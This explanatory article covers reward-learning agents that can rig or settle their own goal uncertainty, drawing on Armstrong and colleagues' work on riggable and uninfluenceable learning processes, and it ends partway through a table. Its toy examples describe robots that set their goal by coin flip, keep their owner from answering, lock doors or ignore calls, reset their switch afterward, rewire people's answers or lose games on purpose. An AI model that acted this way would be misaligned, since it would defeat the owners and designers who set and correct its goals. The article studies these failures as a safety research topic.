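# When learning agents are incentivised to settle their own value uncertainty early

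## What does it mean for an agent to be uncertain about its own goal?

Reward learning is the branch of AI research that studies machines which work out their goals from evidence about what people want, such as an instruction, a choice between two options, or how somebody behaves. No programmer writes the goal down in full beforehand, so for a while the machine has to act, or hold off acting, without knowing what it ought to achieve. Some designs give the machine an incentive to fix a goal at once by some arbitrary means, because it does better by its own scoring than if it waits for a person to tell it the goal.

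*Rigged reward learning*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website where researchers discuss AI safety), gives the standard example. A household robot can either tidy or cook, and its owner uses a switch on the robot to select the right task. The owner will arrive in an hour, and the robot considers either choice equally likely. It could wait, or it could start on whichever task looks best on present information and change course later. It could also flip a coin, set its own switch to match, and gain a full hour of work on a task that now counts as the right one. Depending on how the robot's designers defined "the right task", this last plan can score higher than waiting, even though the coin carries no information about the owner.

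Saying that the robot "prefers" the coin means only that this plan has the highest expected score, not that the robot has feelings or wishes.

### The basic vocabulary

An agent is anything that repeatedly takes an action and gets an observation back. For the robot, driving into the kitchen is an action, and the camera image it receives there is an observation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a history as the alternating sequence of actions and observations, starting with the first action. A history is complete when the agent's run ends. The agent's policy gives the probability of each next action after any history so far, and the environment determines the probability of each next observation.

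A reward function assigns a number to every complete history. The household robot has two candidates, T (which rewards tidying) and C (which rewards cooking). The expected value of a policy under T is the average of T's numbers over all the histories the policy might lead to, each weighted by its probability. If the robot knew that T was right, it would only have to find the policy with the highest expected value under T.

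Many designs give reward step by step and discount later reward, meaning that they count it for less. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward one step ahead by a factor γ between 0 and 1, the reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. With γ at 0.9, a unit of reward two steps away is worth 0.81 now. Armstrong and colleagues need no separate symbol for discounting, because the number a reward function gives a complete history can already be the discounted total. Discounting makes early reward worth more, but it does not by itself increase the value of early information.

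Value uncertainty means that the agent does not know which candidate goal is right and assigns a probability to each. To update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each one by how likely the evidence would be if that candidate were right, then rescales them to add up to one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the robot starts at even odds and then sees a grocery delivery, which it takes to be four times as likely if the owner wants cooking. Its probability for C rises from 50% to 80%. Ramachandran and Amir apply the rule to watching an expert. They assume that the expert mostly picks actions that are good under the expert's own reward function, so each observed action raises the probability of the reward functions that would make it a sensible choice.

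Everything so far comes from ordinary decision theory, which lacks a learning process: a rule that takes a complete history and returns a probability for each candidate reward function, written P(R | h). Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice. The candidates are a reward function for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor, and whichever parent the child asks gives a definite answer. There are four possible histories (mother or father, banker or doctor), and the learning process assigns probability 1 to the reward function for the career the parent named. Partway through a history, the agent can only estimate the probabilities the rule will return at the end, and *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* defines the agent's current beliefs about its goal as that estimate.

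This definition does not require a learning process to track the truth. A rule under which rain on Tuesday makes banking the right career also maps histories to probabilities, so it qualifies as a learning process. Producing such a map is necessary for anything that deserves the name "learning", but it is not sufficient.

### Learning first, or learning while acting

Much practical reward learning happens in two stages, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models as follows. The agent does not know the true reward function. The designer collects pairs of partial trajectories (records of what happened over some stretch of time), each with a choice between the two, and fits a proxy reward function to those choices. The agent then optimises the proxy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, often builds its proxy this way.

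The proxy may be badly wrong, but it is fixed by the time the agent acts. The agent's actions cannot change which function scores them, so the agent has nothing to gain from steering the learning.

But fixing the goal in advance has drawbacks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot whose designers learn a reward model from a user, Charlie, and then optimise it over long conversations. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the designers learned the model, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even if he would later have come to doubt them. An essay on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, gives a more everyday reason not to fix the goal, which is that people would like a machine to ask when it is unsure. The machine can use the answers only if it keeps learning while it acts.

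In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human can see, so the assistant is uncertain about its own goal. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (2025) faces about 10^400 possible goals for the human, compared with around ten or fewer in a few earlier studies. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant sees the human's action in each round before choosing its own, and the human's preference can change between rounds.

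Once learning and acting overlap, the agent's score depends on how the learning turns out. Under the rule that Armstrong and colleagues use, the household robot's score for a complete history h is

P(T | h) × T(h) + P(C | h) × C(h).

The history appears twice in each term, determining both how well the robot did at each task and how much that task counts. So a plan can raise the score by getting more tidying or cooking done, or by leading to a history in which the learning process selects a convenient task as the right one. The idea goes back to an agent that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. As *Value learners & wireheading* describes it, that agent searches through possible futures and scores each using the goal probabilities that would hold in that future.

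In the example of the child, banking scores 10 and medicine scores 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", then choosing which parent to ask also determines the career, and asking the mother gives the higher score.

An agent with a stake in what it learns can also have a reason to avoid learning. The Arbital essay describes a delivery robot that is 60% confident its user wants a parcel at home and 40% confident that the user wants it at the office. It acts on its best guess, home, and scores its plans by that guess. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. The user might see the robot and redirect it to the office, which the robot would score as a loss, so it will take a worse route to stay out of sight. Neither this avoidance nor the household robot's hurry to have its question answered could arise if the robots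 finished learning before they began to act.

### Finding out, averaging and making

The household robot's options for its hour differ in what they do to the uncertainty.

The robot finds out what its owner wants by collecting evidence that depends on her wishes. It can wait for her or phone her, for example. Its actions affect how soon the evidence comes and how clear it is, but if she wants the house tidy, the evidence will tend to point to tidying whatever the robot does.

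An agent can average over its candidate reward functions without resolving its uncertainty about which is right. Ramachandran and Amir proved that if an agent's beliefs about the reward function are fixed, its best policy is the one that is optimal for the mean of the candidates. In their setting, reward depends only on the state of the world, so a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in the states it passes through. The weights depend on the policy and the environment, and are the same for every candidate. Valuing a policy under each candidate and averaging the results therefore gives the same answer as valuing it once under the averaged reward function. This means the policy that is optimal for the averaged function also has the highest average value across the candidates.

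Suppose tidying the living room is worth 1 under T and 0 under C, making dinner is worth 0 under T and 1 under C, and scrubbing the kitchen is worth 0.6 under both, since it tidies the house and also prepares for cooking. If T and C are equally likely, the average values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the robot scrubs the kitchen, just as it would if the average were its one certain goal.

*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* points out that an agent that expects no future observation to change its beliefs will act as though its goal were a weighted mixture of its possible goals, however unsure it is. Uncertainty about its goal is therefore not enough to make a machine cautious, contrary to a common intuition. When an unsure agent does hold back, it does so because it expects to learn something.

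An agent makes a goal when it brings about a history that leads its learning process to settle on one candidate as correct, in a way unrelated to what its owner wants. This can be called "arbitrary settlement", and the coin flip is the simplest example. *Uninfluenceable agents* describes it as a sort of artificial "learning" that an agent may resort to when the real learning is slow or incomplete.

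Randomising the reward function settles an agent's uncertainty only if its learning process counts the result. The same post describes an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm the reward function or flip a coin to choose it, with even odds on the two results in both cases. Two learning processes fit this setting. Under one, only the human's answer counts, so an agent that flips the coin remains as uncertain as before. Under the other, either the human's answer or the coin flip settles the goal. To tell whether the flip had settled anything, an observer would have to look at the rule that turns histories into goals, because the coin, the odds and the human are the same under both processes.

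All this assumes that there is something to find out, which is open to dispute. *Learning values, or defining them?* compares the question of whether a teapot is floating somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand. The teapot question has an answer whether or not anyone looks. For the match, people already know all the relevant facts and only have to decide whether "won" means the official result or a result within the rules. The post argues that most proposals for learning human values resemble the football question, because their procedures define the reward function, even though the proposals present them as estimates of a true one. A flaw in such a procedure is then a flaw in the definition, and there is no independent target for a better procedure to converge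 on.

Commenters under *Uninfluenceable agents* argued over the same point. One gave the optimist's case that existing methods treat human values as a fact settled at the start, so there is no need to study learning processes that do otherwise. The pessimist's answer was that people construct their deepest values by reflecting over time, so no such fact exists at the start. Another commenter objected that the values must already be implicit in the algorithm that the brain runs, and asked why anyone should care now how a long reflection comes out if the values appear only at its end. The reply was that caring about the reflection would itself be a "narrow" value, like having a nice time at the moment or staying in control of one's AI systems, rather than an "ambitious" value about how the universe should go in the long run.

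That reply seems about right for household tasks, where the owner usually has a preference for the robot to discover. But suppose she won't decide until she opens the door. Then for the whole hour there is no fact about her choice for the robot to learn, and her decision will set the goal just as the coin would. Unlike the coin, though, she has the authority to set it, and describing the problem as one of missing information leaves that out.

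### Where the problem comes from

Dewey's 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*, proposed giving an agent many possible utility functions (roughly, reward functions) weighted by probability, according to LessWrong's *Value learning* page. A 2012 discussion of "value loading", whose content was credited to Dewey, added a term for the probability that a given utility function is "correct" in a given world. In the same year Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed in *Cake, or death!* that an agent unsure which of the two to hand out could score better by not asking. *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, from June 2014, considered the subtler case of an agent that influences its goal without pushing its beliefs in any predictable direction, and the coin flip comes from that case. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, looked for designs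 that would not manipulate the selection of their own values. His 2017 posts recast the discussion in terms of reinforcement learning, with reward functions in place of utilities, and explained the influence problem through agents that randomise their own preferences. The 2020 paper, which he wrote with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, added theorems and small simulated experiments, with the child and the two parents as its running example.

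## Why would an agent flip a coin to settle its goal?

In 2017, Armstrong used the household robot to distinguish two failures of reward learning. In one, cooking has a higher expected reward than tidying, so the robot sets its own switch to "cook" or manipulates its owner into choosing cooking. In the other, the robot leaves the odds unchanged but sets the switch by a coin flip to gain the extra hour of work. Armstrong credits the coin-flipping version to "Jessica", probably Jessica Taylor, since she appears in the 2020 paper's acknowledgments.

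The coin carries no information about the owner, so the gain must come from being certain. If agents are scored by the goal they turn out to have, an agent that knows its goal before it acts does at least as well on average as one that doesn't. Whether the certainty comes from the owner or from a coin doesn't affect the robot's own score, provided that the learning process lets the coin settle the goal.

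### The value of knowing the goal

Let p be the probability that T, the tidying reward function, is right. C, the cooking one, then has probability 1 − p. Suppose for now that the robot will never learn any more than this. Every policy it could follow has an expected value under T, written v_T, and an expected value under C, written v_C. The policy's overall score is

p × v_T + (1 − p) × v_C.

Plotted against p, this is a straight line from v_C on the left edge, where cooking is certainly right, to v_T on the right edge, where tidying is. Each policy has its own line. At any p the robot picks the policy whose line is highest, so its best attainable value, W(p), follows the upper edge of all the lines. From left to right, this edge can switch only to lines with a greater slope, so W is convex, meaning that it either runs straight or sags between its endpoints.

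Now suppose that the robot will find out its goal before it starts work. With probability p the goal is T, and the robot scores W(1), the most that any policy can get under T. With probability 1 − p it scores W(0). On average it gets p × W(1) + (1 − p) × W(0), which is a point on the chord, the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. The gain from settling is the expected value of knowing the goal before acting minus the best expected value without knowing it, or in other words the height of the chord above the curve:

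G(p) = p × W(1) + (1 − p) × W(0) − W(p).

A convex curve never rises above its chord, so G(p) is never negative. The unsure robot's best policy may fall short of W(1) if T is right and of W(0) if C is right. G(p) is the average of these two shortfalls, weighted by probability. So as long as both goals are possible, G(p) is zero only when a single policy is best for both.

The curve's convex shape has been known since the 1970s from work on planning by agents that cannot observe the whole state of the world. The robot is such an agent, because its own goal is hidden from it. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits Sondik with showing that a finite set of straight lines is enough to describe the best value over a finite number of steps. With no limit on the number of steps, the curve may need infinitely many lines, but it stays convex,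 and *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses that property to guide a learning algorithm. Wei (2024) concludes from the convexity, in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, that more certain beliefs generally go with higher values.

This result is closely related to what philosophers call Good's theorem, after a 1967 proof. The theorem holds that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing what to do. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the proof with the example of a government that wants to maximise the country's total income after tax. It can impose one tax regime everywhere or pick the best regime for each state. Picking state by state does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well in total. The robot's two possible goals correspond to the states, and knowing which goal it has lets it pick the best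 policy for that goal.

Good's theorem alone does not justify flipping the coin, however. Ahmed and Salow stress that the observation must not affect any event on which the success of the agent's options depends. A coin that sets the goal violates this condition, because whether an hour of tidying counts as a success now depends on how the coin lands. An agent that is uncertain about a fixed fact has no reason to flip a coin unconnected with that fact, but the household robot has a reason to flip because its score depends on the goal that its learning process ends up selecting. The flip moves p to 0 or 1, as an honest answer would, and so moves the robot from the curve up to the chord.

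The theorem has exceptions too, according to Ahmed and Salow. Imagine a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, which a viewer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand points to an odd number, two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, and vice versa, so looking supports the wrong answer to "odd or even?". If she is about to bet on that question, she would do better not to look. Looking misleads her because she doesn't know exactly what she has learned. The chord argument assumes that the robot does know what it has learned, which is a safer assumption for a coin flip than for an owner's unclear answer.

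### Eight hours of housework

The formula becomes very simple when the robot must choose between two exclusive tasks. Let tidying be worth a if T is right and nothing otherwise, and let cooking be worth b if C is right and nothing otherwise. A robot that has to guess can expect pa from tidying or (1 − p)b from cooking, and it takes the larger. A robot that knows its goal collects the sum of the two on average. The difference is the smaller one:

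G(p) = min(pa, (1 − p)b).

The gain from flipping a coin is largest when the two tasks look equally good, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of what its owner wants. With a and b both equal to 1, the gain is 0.5 at even odds, 0.2 when the robot is 80% sure of one task, and 0.05 when it is 95% sure.

In an invented example, the robot has an eight-hour day. Each hour on the right task earns 1 and each hour on the wrong task earns 0. The two tasks are equally likely to be the right one, and the owner will arrive after one hour and announce her choice.

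If the robot stands idle until she comes, it scores 7. It does better to start on either task and switch if necessary. The first hour is then worth 0.5 on average and the other seven are worth 7, for a total of 7.5. From here on, "waiting" means that the robot keeps working in this way but leaves the question open.

If the robot flips a coin and its learning process permanently accepts the result, the robot spends all eight hours on a task that counts as right and scores 8. The extra 0.5 comes from the one hour in which it would otherwise have had to guess.

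The coin matches the owner's eventual choice half the time. The robot's work is worth 8 to her when it matches and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 4, whereas waiting would have been worth 7.5. Flipping the coin therefore raises the robot's own count by 0.5 but lowers the value of its work to her by 3.5.

The robot's gain from flipping depends on how long it would otherwise have to guess, while the owner's loss depends mostly on how much work comes afterwards. On a 100-hour job with the same one-hour wait, the robot would still gain 0.5 by flipping, but its work would be worth 50 to the owner on average instead of 99.5.

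Armstrong and colleagues found the same split in a simulation of the child who asks a parent for career advice. A simulated robot moves around a small grid. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's, and each turn subtracts 0.1. Each parent independently answers "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, and the first answer the robot receives determines its reward function. By the formula, settling the question is worth min(5, 0.5) = 0.5 before the penalty for extra turns. Going straight for the money without asking scores 4.9. Asking the father, who stands nearby, takes two extra turns and scores 5.2, which reflects the gain of 0.5 minus a penalty of 0.2. Asking the mother, who is further away, scores 5.0.

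So the robot learned to ask the father. Armstrong and colleagues then took the mother's answer as the correct one. By that standard, asking the father earns 2.45, less than half of what the robot credits itself with. The father may have a sincere opinion about careers, but his answer carries no information about the mother's, so asking him is no better than flipping a coin as a way to learn hers.

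### What the flip depends on

In the eight-hour example, the robot gains the extra half-unit by flipping a coin because the two goals call for different actions while it waits, the waiting time is worth something, and the learning process lets the coin settle the goal. If any of these conditions is missing, the flip gains nothing.

A coin flip helps the robot only if its possible goals call for different actions while it waits for the owner's answer. In an earlier example, scrubbing the kitchen was worth 0.6 whether the owner wanted tidying or cooking. A robot that scrubs for the first hour and then follows her instructions scores 7.6, so the gain from a flip shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4. If an hour of scrubbing were worth a full 1 under both goals, waiting would score 8, the same as flipping. The goals may still conflict completely for the other seven hours, because the owner will have answered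 by then. A designer can therefore remove the robot's reason to flip by giving it enough tasks that fully serve every possible goal to fill the wait.

Waiting can also take no time away from useful work. Suppose the robot has to spend one of its eight hours on a charger. It can charge while it waits, so it does seven hours of useful work whether it waits or flips the coin.

More generally, a long-run-average objective removes the penalty for waiting. The agent maximises its average reward per hour over an endless run, called the gain of a policy (unrelated to the gain from settling). A robot that waits for one hour averages 7.5/8, or about 0.94 per hour, over a single day. Over 500 hours it averages 0.999, and in the limit it averages 1, the same as if it had flipped. No finite delay affects the long-run average, provided that the robot loses no lasting opportunity in the meantime. *Economic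 Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats this indifference to early events as a drawback, and argues that policies chosen only for their long-run average are not very suitable in practice.

A pure long-run average leaves the robot indifferent between waiting and flipping, so even a slight preference for early reward is enough to make it flip. The usual repair adds such a preference. Among the policies with the best long-run average, a designer can prefer those with the highest bias, which *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes as the immediate reward that a policy gathers compared with its gain (its long-run average). For the robot, bias is the sum of how far each hour's reward falls above or below 1. Waiting comes to −0.5 and flipping comes to 0, so the robot flips.

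The remaining factor is the coin's authority to settle the robot's goal. Under a learning process that accepts only the owner's answer, p is still 0.5 after the flip. The robot can use the coin to pick its task for the first hour, but any other way of picking would work as well, and the robot scores 7.5. If it stuck to the coin's task all day despite her answer, it would score 4 by its own count as well as by hers. The robot's score now agrees with the owner's, so the robot has no incentive to flip the coin.

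A designer can unintentionally let a random answer settle an agent's goal. In *Reward function learning*, a robot that could either cook or wash can ask an adult what to do, or it can ask an infant, who is one square closer and answers at random. The learning process accepts the first answer and never updates again, so the best policy is to ask the infant, because that saves a step. A harmless-sounding instruction like "ask someone in the house and do what they say" would be enough to produce this behaviour.

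### When the owner can overrule the coin

The infant's answer is a final settlement, meaning that nothing later can change the goal. The eight-hour example also assumed one, because the robot's learning process had already fixed its goal when the owner walked in and asked for dinner.

A settlement is overridable if later evidence can replace it. Suppose that the coin sets the goal for the time being, but that the owner's answer replaces it when she arrives and then applies to the whole day, including the hour already worked. The robot flips, gets "tidy" and tidies for an hour. If she then says "tidy", the hour was worth 1, and if she says "cook", it was worth 0. The average is 0.5, the remaining seven hours bring in 7, and the total is 7.5. Flipping has gained the robot nothing over waiting. (It matters that her answer covers the whole day. If the coin's goal still determined the score for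 the first hour, the robot would get 1 for that hour and 8 in total.)

But this calculation assumes that the owner gets to answer. If she never does, the coin's result stands and the robot scores 8. So a robot that has flipped the coin does better, by its own count, if it can keep her from answering, for example by locking the door or ignoring her calls. It would still score higher if this took up to half an hour of its working time.

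The flip also turns her visit from a gain for the robot into a loss. Before the flip, the robot can expect 7.5 if she comes and 4 if she doesn't, so her arrival raises its expected value by 3.5. Once a coin has set the goal, her arrival lowers its expected value by 0.5. This seems a worse problem than the original one, because an override gives the robot a reason to interfere with her, whereas under final settlement it could ignore her.

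An agent may also have reason to settle its goal after it has acted. *Reward function learning: the value function* describes a robot with two levers, one that sets its goal to cooking and one that sets it to washing. The most recent setting applies to everything the robot has done. Two pizzas are waiting in one square and a splash of mud in another. The best plan is to cook the pizzas first, then go to the cooking lever, pull it and shut down. Pulling the lever makes the cooking count in full, even though it doesn't improve the meal.

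The household robot could do the same. It could tidy for an hour, let its owner ask for dinner, wait for her to go out again, and then turn the switch back to "tidy". It would again count eight good hours. An override protects the owner only if the robot can neither prevent her answer nor replace it afterwards.

### Why a coin and not a choice

So far the two tasks have earned equal rewards, so the robot has gained nothing by flipping a coin. It could have set its switch to "tidy" without one and still scored 8.

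Flipping a coin is a worse plan when the payoffs are unequal. In a changed version of the invented example, an hour of cooking earns 2 when cooking is right, while an hour of tidying still earns 1 when tidying is right. A robot that waits will cook during the first hour, since that is the better guess.

| Plan | Score by the robot's count | Score by the owner's eventual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the owner | 11.5 | 11.5 |
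| Flip a fair coin, final | 12 | 6 |
| Set the switch to "cook", final | 16 | 8 |

The robot still scores higher by flipping than by waiting, but it scores much higher than either by choosing the easier goal. Flipping can never score higher than choosing the easier goal, because a coin flip gives an average of the two ends of the chord, and an average can't exceed the higher end. The coin flip is the worst of the three plans for the owner.

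The pizza robot shows the same thing. By the post's figures, it scores 0.8 if it sets its goal to cooking and at most 0.35 if it sets it to washing, so choosing a lever at random would average 0.575. That is worse than deliberately choosing cooking. It is also slightly worse than the 0.6 the robot would get by cooking the pizzas, washing up the mud and leaving both levers alone, because doing both jobs lowers the score less than walking to a lever does.

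*Learning and manipulating learning* gives an example without levers or a coin. An AI that is supposed to find out whether people prefer cake or death could write one of the two words on the ground, choosing whichever is easier for it to maximise, and then treat what it wrote as the truth.

An agent has a use for randomness only when something stops it from choosing the outcome directly. Here, the restriction is that the learning process must be unriggable, meaning that its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. Setting the switch to "cook" would raise the probability of cooking from 50% to 100%, so the restriction rules it out. A fair coin is allowed because it moves the probability to 100% half the time and to 0% half the time, which keeps the average at 50%. In the statistical terms used in *Learning and manipulating learning*, the agent can't change the expectation of its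 reward function, but it may be able to change the variance.

Economists have studied the same loophole. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* shows that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing what evidence to gather and show, even when the judge is perfectly rational, because Bayes's rule fixes only the average of the judge's later beliefs, not their spread. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) restates the result in general form. The persuader can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the starting belief, and the best achievable value lies on the concave closure of the payoff curve, which is the lowest curve that covers it without sagging between any two of its points.

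The robot is both prosecutor and judge. Its payoff curve, W, sags between its endpoints, so the concave closure is the chord joining them. A robot that can't steer its average belief, but can otherwise spread its beliefs as it likes, therefore does best by settling the question completely. A partial hint would leave its expected payoff below the chord unless one policy were already good enough for both goals. Because the robot can't steer, the coin has to match its current odds. If the owner is 80% likely to want cooking, only a coin weighted 80 to 20 in favour of cooking keeps the average belief where it was.

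A coin flip therefore leaves the expected result unchanged only while the robot's odds match the coin's. Suppose the robot starts with a fair coin and even odds, then sees its owner's shopping list, which raises the probability of cooking to 80%. Flipping the coin would now lower that probability to 50%, so the robot can again shift the expected result by deciding whether to flip. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* makes the same point with the two parents. As long as the robot thinks they are equally likely to say "banker", it can't influence the expected answer by choosing which one to ask. If it finds one parent's diary, the two probabilities will probably differ, and its choice of parent will then affect the expected answer.

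A designer who wanted to allow the coin but forbid steering would have to keep adjusting the coin's odds to match everything the robot learns about its owner. Few real switches would work like that. A robot that can set its own switch at random can usually also set it on purpose, and it will score higher by choosing unless both goals yield the same reward.

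## When can an agent influence which goal it learns?

The household robot might leave its switch for its owner to set, choose the setting itself, or flip a coin to decide. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish these cases with two conditions on the learning process. Unriggability rules out the robot choosing the setting but allows a fair coin. Uninfluenceability also rules out the coin, because it requires the goal to depend only on facts that the agent can't change.

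Whether a process meets these conditions depends partly on the agent's prior, which gives a probability to each environment the agent might be in (that is, each way the world might respond to its actions). The same learning process can be riggable under one prior and uninfluenceable under another.

### The conditions in symbols

Multiplying each candidate reward function R by its probability after a complete history h, and adding up the results, gives an averaged reward function:

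e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R.

For the household robot, e(h) is C if the owner asked for dinner. If nobody has told the robot anything, e(h) may be half of T plus half of C.

Any policy π leads to various complete histories with various probabilities, so it has an expected e as well. A learning process is unriggable, for a given prior, if for every partial history h′ the sum

Σ P(h | h′, π) × e(h)

comes out the same for every policy π. The sum runs over all complete histories h. If it depends on the policy, the process is riggable. With only two distinct candidates, the condition concerns a single number: the probability that the process finally gives to T must have the same expected value whatever the robot does.

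A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ) assigns goals to environments, with μ standing for an environment, such that for every complete history

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent uses its history only as evidence about which environment, μ, it is in, and μ determines the goal (or the odds of each goal). The agent's actions can affect the quality of its evidence about μ, but they can't change μ. Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to show how this differs from a riggable process. If an agent must maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, its learning process is uninfluenceable. If it must instead maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself.

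*Reward function learning* splits unriggability into two requirements that are easy to meet separately. The agent's current probabilities must equal the probabilities it expects to have later, and they must not depend on its plans. Suppose the robot with one lever for cooking and one for washing keeps its probability for cooking at 0.5 until it pulls a lever. That probability doesn't depend on its plans, but if it plans to pull the cooking lever, it expects the 0.5 to become 1. If it instead moves to 1 as soon as it makes the plan, its current probability matches the one it expects later but now depends on the plan. No choice of intermediate probabilities can meet both requirements, because the lever the robot pulls determines its final goal.

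### One question under three priors

The example of a child asking a parent for career advice shows how much the prior matters, because the learning process stays the same and only the child's beliefs about the parents change.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable. Armstrong and colleagues say that this is not really learning, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

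If instead each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. The four possible environments each have probability 1/4, and asking either parent leads to banking half the time and medicine half the time.

The process is still influenceable. Suppose some rule did assign a goal to each environment, and consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking without knowing whether the father would have said "banker" or "doctor". The child's probability for banking is therefore an average of the rule's probabilities for banking in those two cases. That average can equal 1 only if both probabilities equal 1, so the rule has to make banking the goal in this environment. But a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain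 of medicine, so by the same reasoning the rule has to make medicine the goal there. It can't do both, so no such rule exists.

If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Both say "banker" in one environment and "doctor" in the other, so asking either parent reveals which environment the child is in.

A single conversation looks the same whether the parents answer independently or always agree. In both cases, the child asks one parent and is equally likely to hear either answer. The cases differ in what the other parent would have said, which the child never hears.

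### What a fixed average leaves open

A Bayesian can't expect new evidence to move a belief in a particular direction. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the derivation. Suppose that an agent is about to observe either o or not-o. The expected value of its later probability for a hypothesis H is

P(H | o) × P(o) + P(H | not-o) × P(not-o) = P(H),

which is the probability it already has. This principle is known as conservation of expected evidence. Armstrong proposed the same requirement for values: no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is the correct one. He called it "conservation of expected ethics". *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn’t enough* notes that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same idea under the name Weak Desire Reflection.

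The rules of probability guarantee conservation for beliefs about facts, but not for goals. They allow a learning process like "the goal is whatever the switch is set to", so a designer has to build conservation in.

At every step of an unriggable process, the average of e over the possible next observations equals the current e, whatever action the agent takes. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A gambler's fortune is a martingale if she plays only fair games. She can't change its expected value, but she can choose how much it might vary, for example by staking everything on one toss. Similarly, a robot that settles its goal with a fair coin leaves the average of e unchanged but resolves its uncertainty all at once.

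The condition also permits something worse than a coin flip. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides an agent's side and goal in a chess game. On heads it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, and on tails it plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two goals but not the two sides. With or without the swap, it has a 50% chance of ending up with "white wins" as its goal, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent always wants its own side to lose. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals, and the designer gets a player that loses on purpose. To use invented figures and ignore draws, suppose the agent would win half its games if it tried to win and lose nearly all of them if it tried to lose. The swap then raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly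 1.

The chess agent gains no certainty by swapping, since it would have learned its goal from the toss anyway. The swap changes which goal goes with which situation, a change that can't be seen in an average over both situations.

The same loophole exists for agents that learn from people. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* lists several things an AI could do when its goal depends on people's answers. It could ask casually or emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other, or one that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite. If both answers are equally likely, none of these changes the expected goal. The last method needs those even odds, because if people were 80% likely to give one answer, reversing their answers would cut its probability to 20%, which an unriggable process would rule out.

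Armstrong had found a less violent case in 2015. An agent doesn't know whether it should value cake or death. One is easy to produce, so the agent can make three of it, and the other is hard, so it can make only one. The agent will learn which is easy before it has to act. With no further information about its values, it makes three of the easy thing and expects to score 1.5, because there is a 50% chance that the easy thing is the right one. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the hard thing is the right one. If it listens, it will make one of the hard thing and score 1. Cake and death are interchangeable in this example, so the message doesn't change the probability that either is the right value, but the agent still expects to score more by not hearing it.

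His solution was to require conservation given any fact, as well as overall. For example, the expected probability of each goal, given that cake is hard, must be the same whether or not the agent listens. If cake is hard and the agent listens, it will conclude that cake is right. It must therefore treat cake as right when cake is hard even if it doesn't listen, so blocking its ears gains it nothing. The chess agent also violates this stronger requirement, because the swap completely changes its goal given that the toss comes up heads. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* similarly describes uninfluenceability as being unriggable in all background information about the universe.

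### Why more information breaks the balance

With two parents, the process is unriggable only if the mother and father are equally likely to say "banker". Both say it in one environment, only the mother says it in another, and only the father says it in a third. The environment where both say it contributes equally to each parent's probability, so the two probabilities are equal only if the "mother alone" and "father alone" environments are equally likely.

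Reading one parent's diary can change this. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that after reading the mother's diary, the child is 90% sure she will say "banker", but still puts the chance that the father will say it at 50%. Asking the mother now has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, compared with 5.5 for asking the father.

The definition of unriggability covers every partial history, so a process was never unriggable if the child might have found the diary before asking. An unriggable process can therefore be influenceable only if the agent never comes across information about one source but not the other. This condition can hold in a toy problem, but it is very unlikely to hold for a household robot that sees its owner's shopping list.

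This weakness doesn't arise when the parents are certain to agree. Neither can say "banker" without the other, so the two probabilities that have to match are both zero. The child now learns as much about the father's answer from the mother's diary as it does about hers. Its expectations may change a lot, but they change equally for both parents, so the choice between them still doesn't affect the expected goal.

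### What the theorems prove

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. After any partial history, its expected e is the average of the environments' own goals, weighted by how probable each environment is at that point. This average doesn't depend on the agent's future policy.

Riggable processes can lead an agent to follow one policy even though another would give a higher score under every candidate reward function, however things turn out. Armstrong and colleagues call this failure sacrificing reward with certainty. They show it by taking the case where the child knows that the parents disagree and adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother.

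| Action | Score under banking | Score under medicine | Goal the answer selects | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
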